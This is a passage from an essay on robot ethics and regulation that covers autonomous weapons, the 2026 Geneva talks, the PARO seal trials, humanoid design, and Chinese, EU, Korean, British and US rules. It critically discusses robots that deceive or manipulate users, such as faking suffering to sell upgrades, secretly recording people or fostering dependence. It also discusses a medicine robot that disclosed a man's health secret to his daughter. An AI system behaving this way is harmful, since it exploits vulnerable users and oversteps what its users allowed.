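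This protects enemy soldiers as well as civilians, so Arkin cannot answer it with figures about civilian deaths. George Orwell described a case in which such understanding mattered. In the Spanish Civil War he had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire, because the man was so visibly a fellow creature. The law allowed the shot, and no programmer would have thought of a rule about trousers. (Soldiers' feelings also lead to massacres, as Arkin would point out.)

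The argument's main problem is that its first premise condemns much of ordinary warfare. Gunners shell positions they cannot see, and nobody considers each man in the trench. Müller observes that designing weapons is legal and "arguably ethical", so critics need a special argument for why robotic ones are wrong. A critic might reply that an officer at least chose to shell that trench at that moment. But an officer who launches an autonomous weapon also chooses something, and the strength of the objection depends on how much. It is strong if she sends the weapon to search a city for a week for men with rifles, but weak if she sends it against a column of tanks she identified ten minutes earlier. The objection hardly applies to a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles.

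Robert Sparrow, who favours a prohibition, conceded part of this in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He wrote that the strongest form of the dignity argument treats the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a means by which people kill, whether its use shows disrespect depends largely on convention. Most codes of robot ethics insist that humans are the responsible agents, so anyone who accepts those codes can make only the weaker argument from convention. Conventions can still matter, as they do in how people treat the dead, but they can change.

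Arkin answers objections of principle by arguing that the number of civilians who now die in war is unacceptable. A woman whose village lies in the path of an advancing army may well prefer a machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, and it would be odd to tell her that being shot by a frightened young soldier is more dignified. Her preference deserves a lot of weight, but it supports using the machine only if someone has shown that it makes fewer mistakes in villages like hers. Arkin's own governor ran only in simulation.

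### Who would answer for the killing?

Designers can more easily meet Sparrow's older objection that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing by such a weapon. Arkin's design included a component that makes the operator explicitly accept responsibility before a mission and records any decision to override the governor. In the 2016 chapter, Müller went further and argued that autonomous weapons would make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes.

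That is plausible for a weapon that logs what it detected and who launched it, since soldiers who commit crimes seldom leave such a record. But the army owns the log, so it would help a victim's family only if an independent investigator could read it. An officer's signature also means little if she could not have predicted what the weapon would do, because she takes the blame for a choice she hardly made. The objection is therefore a reason to forbid unpredictable weapons and secret logs, but not every weapon that picks its own targets.

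### What did the 2026 review conference decide?

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set a 2026 deadline for starting treaty negotiations. In August he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", as The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

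The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots' own count of states supporting a binding instrument had reached 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States preferred voluntary norms. According to Jurist, Russia held that humanitarian law already governs these weapons.

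*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened overnight. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions", but by 3:30 that phrase was gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the conference's president, Julien Thöni, confirmed the change of verb in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

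A group of government experts now has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Thöni and the Swiss government called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The UN's disarmament chief, quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), said the glass was half full or half empty.

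The pessimistic reading of the result seems closer to the truth. Either of the two states that resisted binding rules can block them again in 2028, and activists say that armies have already used drones that strike independently in a few conflicts. But the result isn't evidence about whether the weapons are wrong, since states with advanced weapons would resist limits on them either way.

States that want a ban could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did in 1997 for anti-personnel mines. They may have the votes. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports support in the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Such a treaty would not bind countries that refused to join, probably including the leading producers.

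Thöni expects the coming talks to determine which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can only regulate. Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and restricting the rest by target, place and duration. This would ban the week-long search for men with rifles but allow the ship's gun, which is roughly the conclusion the arguments about dignity and responsibility support.

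### Is comfort from a robot a real benefit?

PARO is a robot seal cub with artificial fur. It moves its head and flippers, coos when someone strokes it, and can learn to respond to a name. Many care homes use it with residents who have dementia. In *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued against giving older people such companions:

1. A robot companion comforts its owner because she feels that it is fond of her.
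2. It is not fond of anybody.
3. People want others to care about them, and merely believing that somebody does is not the same good.
4. So her comfort rests on a delusion and is no real benefit to her, and it is wrong to build robots in order to produce it.

Most people would accept the third claim if it were applied to a husband who had only pretended for forty years to love his wife. The first claim is more doubtful, because people cry at films and talk to their cars without being deluded about either. Sparrow and Sparrow also feared that robots would reduce older people's contact with other people, a worry that would remain even if nobody were deceived.

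The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh replied in *Are Emotional Robots Deceptive?* (2012) that critics hold robots to a standard of sincerity that humans do not meet. A tired nurse may smile at a patient without feeling cheerful, and few would call her a fraud. Coeckelbergh later compared the makers of such robots to stage magicians, whose audiences help to create the illusion. This is a good reply for users who know that their robot is a machine, but it is weaker for people with advanced dementia, who may not know this.

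John Danaher separated three kinds of robot deception in *Robot Betrayal* (2020):

| Kind | What the robot misleads people about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External state | Something in the outside world | It tells a widow that her son has phoned when he hasn't |
| Superficial state | A feeling or ability that it seems to have but lacks | It coos as though it enjoyed her stroking it |
| Hidden state | An ability or purpose that it has but conceals | It secretly records what she says to her visitors |

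Danaher thinks that superficial-state deception is not really deception, because consistent behaviour is our best evidence of anyone's inner states. He considers hidden-state deception the most serious kind and compares it to betrayal.

He is right that a secret microphone is worse than a coo, but his defence of the coo goes too far. We have other evidence about PARO, since engineers wrote its program and know what makes it coo. A fake display of feeling can also do harm without concealing anything, as when a robot dog seems to suffer until its owner pays for an upgrade. Such displays can keep people attached to a machine for longer than is good for them, a problem that Chinese rules on emotional dependence address. It seems better to ask what a company uses the display for than whether it counts as deception.

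### What trials of PARO have found

Sparrow and Sparrow's argument would matter less if the PARO seal did a great deal of good. Reviewers who combine trials express results as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. *How do "robopets" impact the health and well‐being of residents in care homes?* combined trials of PARO. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, a review of reviews, reports an analysis by Ong and colleagues of 14 studies with 1,256 participants, which covered PARO, other robots and lifelike dolls.

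| Outcome | PARO alone | Several robots and dolls |
|---|---|---|
| Agitation | −0.32 | −0.38 |
| Depression | 0.09, not significant | 0.05, not significant |
| Positive mood | – | 0.43 |
| Social interaction | – | 0.49 |
| Quality of life | – | 0.09, not significant |

An effect of −0.32 means that the average resident with PARO was calmer than about 63% of those without it. That would be useful on a noisy ward, but *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* drew the figure from only two trials, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.61 to a negligible −0.04.

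The seal also seems to suit some residents better than others. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study in which people with milder impairment and less agitation benefited more. The researchers advised against using PARO with severely agitated people, so it may help least those who most need calming. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* also notes a dementia trial of a social robot in which some symptoms, including irritability, became worse.

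The results depend on what researchers compare PARO with. In a small New Zealand study listed in *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, residents touched and talked to the seal more than they did the home's dog. The most revealing comparison is with a PARO whose robotic features are disabled. Wendy Moyle and colleagues ran a trial in 2017 with 415 residents of 28 Australian care homes, who received a working PARO, a disabled one, or usual care. On video, residents with the working robot were less agitated than those with usual care, but a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference among the groups. The working robot's only advantage over the disabled one was that residents looked at it and talked to it more.

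This result counts against the claim that the comfort depends on a delusion, because if PARO's cooing and wriggling add little, the comfort may come largely from holding something soft. But it also weakens the case for buying the robot. A care home could give residents a plush seal first, at a tiny fraction of the price, and keep PARO for those who ignore the toy but enjoy the robot.

### Is there anything wrong with a human shape?

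In *Responsible Humanoids*, Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026) ask whether a responsible humanoid is a contradiction in terms. Lemaignan works for PAL Robotics, which makes the humanoid Ari. The paper's central argument is that people react to a robot's gaze, tone and gestures as they would to another person's, so they trust it before anyone has shown that it is reliable. Companies may then build machines that are "trust-inducing rather than trustworthy".

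They support this by argument, not a new experiment, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *RESPONSIBLE PERSONALISATION* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that compare physical robots with screens and speakers. Two found no significant difference in trust, although in one of them people were more willing to keep using a robot than a speaker after it had failed. In healthcare, people trusted a robot more than a tablet and followed its instructions more. These studies test the effect of having a body, not of having a humanlike one. People can also overtrust a machine that looks nothing like a person. The robot that volunteers followed through artificial smoke at Georgia Tech was a wheeled platform with lights and two pointers for arms.

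Some other objections don't depend on psychology. A robot on two legs has to keep balancing, which uses a lot of power, and it can fall on someone, particularly if somebody switches it off in an emergency. Lemaignan and colleagues say that current standards for industrial and mobile robots do not adequately cover this risk. They also report that manufacturers often reuse prototype software in factories, care homes and schools without systematically testing it for each. Some older people who live alone find certain robot companions infantilising.

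Those who favour the human form reply that buildings and tools already fit human bodies, so one humanoid could climb stairs, open doors and use a drill. It could also switch between jobs that now need several machines. Prices have dropped from perhaps millions of dollars a decade ago to about $16,000 for one model. For some people the human likeness is itself useful. Lemaignan and colleagues accept that it helps in robots for autistic children, but they find few established uses for humanoids, one of which is moving bins.

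The need to climb stairs and use drills can justify giving a robot hands and sometimes legs, but not eyes, eyebrows or a warm voice. A warehouse robot can do without a face, which removes much of the objection about trust. A robot that teaches an autistic child may need a face but can have wheels instead of legs, which avoids most of the danger of falling. Few jobs require both a face and legs, so a company that wants both should have to explain why.

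*Humanoid Factors* (2026) recommends teaching the public what humanoids can do and what they are not responsible for. That would help, but the companies that profit when people overestimate humanoids should not leave schools and journalists to correct the impression.

### When is the answer not to build?

One test is to imagine that the robot works perfectly. If the objection disappears, better engineering might meet it, but if the objection gets worse, the problem is the robot's purpose. A robot dog that extracts money from lonely people does more harm the better it imitates suffering, and a weapon that targets people by ethnicity does the most harm when it never misses. No design can make such robots conform to any defensible set of values, so a requirement to conform forbids them.

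Some robots have an acceptable purpose but need a kind of judgement that nobody has shown they have. If their mistakes would also be irreversible, the people who want to build them should have to produce the evidence first. This is a reason to wait only until that evidence exists. Nobody has yet shown that a weapon can tell a fighter from a farmer in a village, which is why even Arkin accepts a moratorium. Developers can still do research and run simulations in the meantime. No amount of evidence would satisfy people who think dignity requires a human to decide on each death, and they would class the weapon with robots whose purpose is wrong.

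A robot can also be unjustified because a less objectionable alternative would do nearly as well, such as a plush seal, a faceless gripper or a weapon under remote control. Whether the alternative would do depends on the circumstances. For example, a particular resident may not respond to the plush seal, and a remotely controlled weapon may lose its radio link in a particular valley.

The hardest robots to judge are those that are acceptable only if their buyers show restraint. A manufacturer may program a weapon to attack only tanks, but an army that can edit the list of targets can add people to it. If nobody outside the army can inspect the list, the manufacturer should judge the weapon by what the army could make it do, and may have to refuse the sale.

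Care homes should also use robots with restraint. PARO, a robotic seal, can be good for a resident who enjoys it, provided that people visit her as often as before. A manager should not buy it in order to cancel the afternoon visits, because the resident would lose company that the robot cannot replace.

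## What do governments now require?

Governments have mostly regulated what robots may do to people's bodies and data. In most countries, no law on robots would stop a care-home manager from replacing afternoon visits with a robotic seal. China now wants to regulate how robots affect people's feelings as well, and two of its ministries published documents on the subject within three days in late 2026.

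### China's guidelines for researchers

On 30 November 2026 China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. Wen (2026), in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, a report for the state news agency, lists their five principles:

- put people first and improve their well-being;
- keep robots safe and controllable, under human oversight;
- protect privacy and collect only necessary data;
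- be fair and inclusive;
- take responsibility, so that investigators can trace failures.

Few codes of robot ethics would contradict any of this, and the detailed demands matter more. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), developers should mark a robot so that people easily recognise it as one, and it must not "deliberately imitate human identity" in ways that could mislead. People must keep final control, including the ability to pause, adjust or end what the robot is doing. If a robot keeps learning, its developers should define which decisions it may make alone and when a person must confirm.

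The guidelines are most demanding for developers of robots that are meant for children, older people or disabled people, or that offer long-term companionship. These developers should assess whether users may become attached, dependent or unable to stop using the robot, and should give users a way to end the relationship. They may not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment.

An inspector would struggle to check the rule on optimisation by watching a robot, because one that people happen to love may behave just like one tuned to be loved. She would need to see what the company measured when it trained and tested the robot. Even then, the company could optimise for "satisfaction", which may well rise with attachment.

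Liu (2026), in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, quotes Li Tao, a researcher at Nankai University, who reads the first principle as putting people's safety ahead of efficiency when the two conflict. Liu also reports that developers should reassess a robot's risks after a major technical update, a new function, an increase in autonomy or a change of setting. The new AI model that led the medicine robot to write to the man's daughter would probably count as a major update, so the robot's maker should have reassessed its risks.

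The ethics guidelines for intelligent robot research and development are for research institutes and researchers to use as a reference, according to Gu (2026) in *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*. A developer who ignores them faces a penalty only if he also breaks another rule. The *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, is binding and requires organisations that do AI research in ethically sensitive areas to set up an ethics review committee. The guidelines may have most of their effect through these committees, which need criteria for judging projects. The guidelines are more specific than a 2024 document from Shanghai that any organisation can sign. According to Xinmin Weekly (2025), that document seeks to make the design, development and use of humanoids accord with human ethical values.

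### The planned standard for humanoids

On 2 December the industry ministry proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. So far it has published only a plan to write the standard, which is not yet binding, and the public can comment on that plan from 3 to 9 December. Some news coverage made the proposal sound further along than it is. CNN Business Arabic's *الصين تضع قواعد للحفاظ على العلاقات بين الإنسان والروبوت* (2026), for instance, reported that the ministry had issued draft rules.

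Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, describe what the standard is to contain:

| Planned demand | Main value | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reminding people that it is a robot while it is switched on | Honesty | Use |
| Get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact | Autonomy, dignity | Use |
| Provide a one-touch switch that turns off the emotional mode | Autonomy | Design and use |
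| Limit excessive emotional companionship and never lead users into dependence | Autonomy, well-being | Design and use |
| Protect private settings automatically, encrypt biometric data and delete data on time | Privacy | Use |
| Tie each robot to a unique identifier that nobody can alter | Accountability | Manufacture to scrapping |
| Destroy all the robot's data irreversibly | Privacy | Scrapping |

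The standard would set out duties for those who develop, make, operate, regulate and recycle humanoids. If the ministry completes the standard, China's law on standardisation would forbid companies to make, sell or import humanoids that do not meet it.

The market probably influenced the timing. In June the manufacturer UBTech launched the U1, a lifelike humanoid that it says can recognise more than 20 emotions. *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (China Daily, 2026) put pre-orders at 13,361, over ten times the number of full-size humanoids the company sold in 2025. UBTech said its robots were for "emotional companionship" and were "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". Within days, two industry bodies responded with a voluntary initiative on companion humanoids. Five months later, the ministry evidently thought voluntary promises were not enough. *China wants humanoid robots to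 have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports the ministry's concern that "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds" threatens human dignity.

The identifier looks like the easiest demand to meet. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a system, already running in June, that can give every humanoid an identity from development to recycling. The system resembles the register that British academics proposed in 2010. But an identifier helps an injured person only if she can use it to look up who is responsible for the robot.

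The requirements about feelings will be harder to write. A robot that lifts a patient out of bed has to hold her tightly, and the standard must settle whether that is intimate contact and who confirms it if she has dementia. A small light could continuously remind people that they are dealing with a robot, but a spoken notice every minute would be too disruptive on a hospital ward. The switch for the emotional mode helps a user who wants less affection from his robot. Someone who already depends on the robot is the least likely to use it, so the default setting matters a great deal.

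The standard would also apply only to humanoids, so a robot dog that whimpers until its owner pays for an upgrade could fall outside it. The science ministry's guidelines cover the dog, but they carry no penalties.

### Europe's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament tried to cover robots in general in the resolution it passed in February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Besides the model licences for designers and users, it contained a code for robotics engineers. One of the code's less familiar principles is reversibility, under which a robot should have a model of which of its actions it can undo, and users should be able to undo them. This is a useful test for the medicine robot, which can take back a tablet it has fetched but cannot unsend a message to the man's daughter. That is a reason to have a person confirm the message first.

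The Parliament also asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register for advanced robots. Most controversially, it suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause.

Treating a robot as an "electronic person" would have had a precedent, because the law already treats companies as persons although they have no minds. A company can own money and owe damages, and an electronic person could do the same. But a robot would own only what people had given it, so a manufacturer could put a small sum in the robot's account and leave an injured customer to sue the machine. More than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018. In October 2020 the European Parliament itself concluded that robots did not need legal personality,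 and the Commission never proposed it.

The resolution was not legally binding. Lawmakers have since addressed several of its concerns in laws that bind companies, though none of those laws is about robots alone.

### What European law demands of a robot

Three European Union laws matter most. The AI Act regulates AI systems, including those that control robots. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) covers machine safety, and the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) determines who pays when a product causes harm. In 2026 the EU postponed some of the AI Act's requirements, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready.

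| Rule | Main values | Whom it binds | Stage | Applies from | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | Autonomy, protection of the vulnerable | Sellers and professional users | Release and use | 2 February 2025 | Fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, disclosure of AI | Honesty | Developers | Design | 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% |
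| Product Liability Directive | Safety, accountability | Manufacturers, importers and some others | After harm | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Compensation |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety | Manufacturers, importers, distributors | Design to modification | 20 January 2027 | Withdrawal from sale, national penalties |
| AI Act, high-risk AI | Safety, fundamental rights, human control | Developers and professional users | Design and use | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Up to €15 million or 3% |

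The AI Act bans AI that causes people significant harm by distorting their behaviour, whether through manipulative techniques or by exploiting their age, disability or poverty. A robot dog might break this rule if it faked suffering until a pensioner had spent her savings, but not if it merely made her fond of it. The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so a warehouse cannot legally use its robots to detect boredom in workers. Companion robots that read emotions from faces or voices are legal in private homes, but will probably count as high-risk from December 2027.

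The duty of disclosure is weaker than the one China is planning. Developers must make sure that people are told once that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. A maker could reasonably rely on that exception for a metal humanoid on most streets, but not in a dementia ward, where residents may take the machine for a nurse.

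Developers of high-risk AI will have to manage risks, keep logs and design their systems so that people can oversee and stop them. Where the AI is part of a machine, the 2026 amendments leave much of this to the Machinery Regulation so that manufacturers don't face two overlapping sets of rules. Until January 2027, new robots fall under a 2006 machinery directive, which lawmakers wrote without considering machines that learn.

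The Machinery Regulation includes requirements with moral content. Designers must reduce the psychological stress that may come from working alongside a machine, as well as the danger of being hit by it. A machine with some autonomy must communicate its planned actions in a way operators can understand, which resembles the "what would you do if…?" function that Winfield and colleagues described as optional. An outside body must assess any machine learning that performs a safety function. Records of the software's safety decisions must be available for a year, and anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties.

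None of this would have stopped the message to the man's daughter, because data protection law, not machine safety law, covers whom a robot writes to. Since 2018 a company that handles people's health data has needed a legal ground for passing it on, and without one it risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its turnover. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to deliver security updates separately from new features where technically feasible.

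European countries can add their own rules. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving adopted the ethics commission's rule against choosing victims by personal characteristics. A car whose software does not follow this rule cannot get an operating permit. It is hard to find another case where a contested answer to a moral dilemma has become a condition for putting a robot on the road.

### Who pays under the new directive

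The Product Liability Directive removes part of the responsibility gap by letting an injured person hold a manufacturer liable without showing that anyone was careless. The person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Software counts as a product. After the sale, a manufacturer remains liable for defects that its updates introduce and for failing to supply an update that safety requires.

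Suppose an update makes the medicine robot announce the wrong dose, and the man has a stroke. Under the old rules, he might have had to explain to a court how a neural network made that mistake. The court can now order the company to disclose evidence. If the case is still too complicated for him to prove, and a defect is likely, the court can presume the defect. A recorder in the robot would now protect the company too, because a company that cannot produce its logs may find the presumption hard to rebut.

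The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover a breach of privacy or discrimination by itself. The man whose daughter learned his secret would therefore have to claim under data protection law, which allows compensation for distress. Someone whom a robot treated worse because of her race would have to rely on equality law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm done by AI when somebody was at fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

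In most countries, manufacturers also remain free of liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence suits makers of learning robots, but Simpson and Müller's argument suggests that a court should not accept it from a company that could have measured its robot's failure rate in advance.

### South Korea, Britain and the United States

South Korea has the most specific law on robots in public places. Since 2023 it has allowed delivery robots on the pavement, but only if they have passed a safety certification and their operators carry insurance. The traffic law treats a certified robot as a pedestrian, so it must obey the lights, but the law does not otherwise treat it as a person.

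South Korea's general AI law took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, such as AI used in healthcare or transport. For high-impact AI, they must also manage risks, explain results as far as they can and provide human oversight. The largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is too small to matter much to a large manufacturer. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The country's robot ethics charter is still not binding.

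Britain has no general law on robots. It relies on machinery rules from 2008, on data protection law and on a 1987 act that makes producers pay for defective products. BS 8611 remains voluntary. Self-driving vehicles are the exception, because the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires them to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Before a car may drive itself, a company has to accept responsibility for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat then commits no offence if the car runs a red light. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. This arrangement is close to Champagne's advice that companies accept consequences before release, and it would be a sensible model for care robots. The government plans to bring the whole act into effect in 2027.

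The United States regulates robots by what they do. Employers must keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, but the workplace safety agency has no specific standard for robots. The consumer safety agency can have a dangerous household robot recalled, and the medical regulator reviews surgical robots. Injured people can sue under state law. Congress has passed no general law on how robots should treat people.

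Some American states have more detailed rules. In 2017 Virginia became the first to allow small delivery robots on its pavements, provided they do not unreasonably interfere with pedestrians and each carries its owner's name, contact details and an identification number. The labelling rule applies the EPSRC group's principle that people should be able to find out who is responsible for a robot, so that a wheelchair user whose path is blocked, for example, can see whom to call.

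### Which moral demands have become law?

| Demand | China | European Union | South Korea | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't injure people | Law, more planned for humanoids | Law | Law | Law | Law |
| Protect personal data | Law, more planned for humanoids | Law | Law | Law | Varies by sector and state |
| Disclose that it is a machine | Guidelines, planned for humanoids | Law, unless obvious | Law for some AI | No general duty | No general federal duty |
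| Keep AI decisions under human oversight | Guidelines | Law for high-risk AI from 2027 | Law for high-impact AI | No general duty | No general federal duty |
| Don't foster emotional dependence | Guidelines, planned for humanoids | Only where manipulation does serious harm | No general duty | No general duty | No general federal duty |

Governments passed safety laws long before anyone wrote a code of robot ethics, and they passed privacy laws because of computers. The safety and privacy rules for robots mostly come from these older laws. Requirements that machines disclose that they are machines and that humans oversee them are newer, and governments have adopted them mainly because of AI without a body. The rules on dependence are the only ones in the table that regulators are developing specifically for robots.

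These laws omit several demands that are common in the codes. None limits how often a robot may urge a competent patient to take a tablet he has refused. Managers don't need permission to replace a nurse's company with a robot's, and no rule on robots ensures that a rural clinic can afford one. Li attributes the Chinese principle of inclusiveness partly to the worry that differences in cost and ability will deepen inequality, but the principle is only for reference and does not lower prices. The rules also mostly don't apply to armies. The AI Act excludes military uses, and the talks in Geneva have so far produced no treaty on autonomous weapons.

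Some of these gaps are defensible. A law that fixed the number of reminders would have to set the same number for vitamins and heart drugs, and for forgetful people and stubborn ones. A better rule would require companies to let competent users set the number, and it would be short and easy to test. The gap on replacing human company is harder to defend, because care home inspectors could count visits before and after a robot arrives.

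### Vague rules, and rules that the industry helps to write

Critics of such rules can point to phrases like "excessive emotional companionship". An engineer cannot measure what is "excessive", and a regulator could use the word to punish any company it dislikes. Critics could make the same complaint about the European Machinery Regulation, which requires some machines to respond to people "adequately and appropriately".

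The complaint applies to only parts of these documents. Anyone can check whether a robot has a switch for its emotional mode, whether its identifier can be changed, and whether its memory is empty when it is scrapped. A vague phrase in a law is also of some use if a standard later makes it exact, as European standards are supposed to do for both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. China is using the same method on a large scale. RTHK's *China moots at least 100 standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan to have at least 100 key standards by 2028. The members of the standards committees will therefore decide what "excessive" means.

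Many of those people work for robot makers. TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025) counted 65 proposed members of the industry ministry's committee on humanoids, including academics and executives of Huawei, ZTE and XPeng. SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026), from a European project that tracks Chinese standards, lists a ministry official as chair and five deputy chairmen, four of them from humanoid-robot companies, including Unitree and AgiBot. Stan says both firms and UBTech are helping to draft the ethics standard, so a company with thousands of orders for an emotional companion will help to set the limits on companionship.

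The ministry has conflicting interests too. The Chinese government's 2023 plan, *人形机器人创新发展指导意见*, aimed for mass production of humanoid robots by 2025 and for two or three companies with global influence. Xinhua reports that the robotics industry's revenue was 165.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 24.5% from a year earlier. Officials who want such growth to continue have a reason to choose rules that the leading firms can easily meet.

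Keeping companies out would still be a mistake, because a committee without engineers might demand a switch that also turns off the fall alarm. European standards bodies also rely heavily on experts whom companies pay to attend. Some rules in the Chinese plan go against the industry's interests. The ban on encouraging dependence threatens the most obvious way to make money from a companion robot, and the requirement for an identifier that nobody can alter makes it harder for a company to disown a robot that has hurt someone. Large firms may accept such rules partly because they will burden smaller rivals more, but users still benefit.

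The more serious problem is the absence of the people whom robots will lift, film and befriend. SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* reports that more than 120 organisations, including research institutes, took part in the framework to which such standards belong, but involving many organisations is no substitute for asking those people. In Zhong and Schmiedel's nursing home, residents and carers wanted different things from the same machine, and the researchers had to interview them to find out. The ministry has allowed seven days for comments on its plan, and few care-home residents will hear of it in that time. Before it fixes the text, the ministry should send someone to ask them how often they want a robot to remind them that it is a machine.
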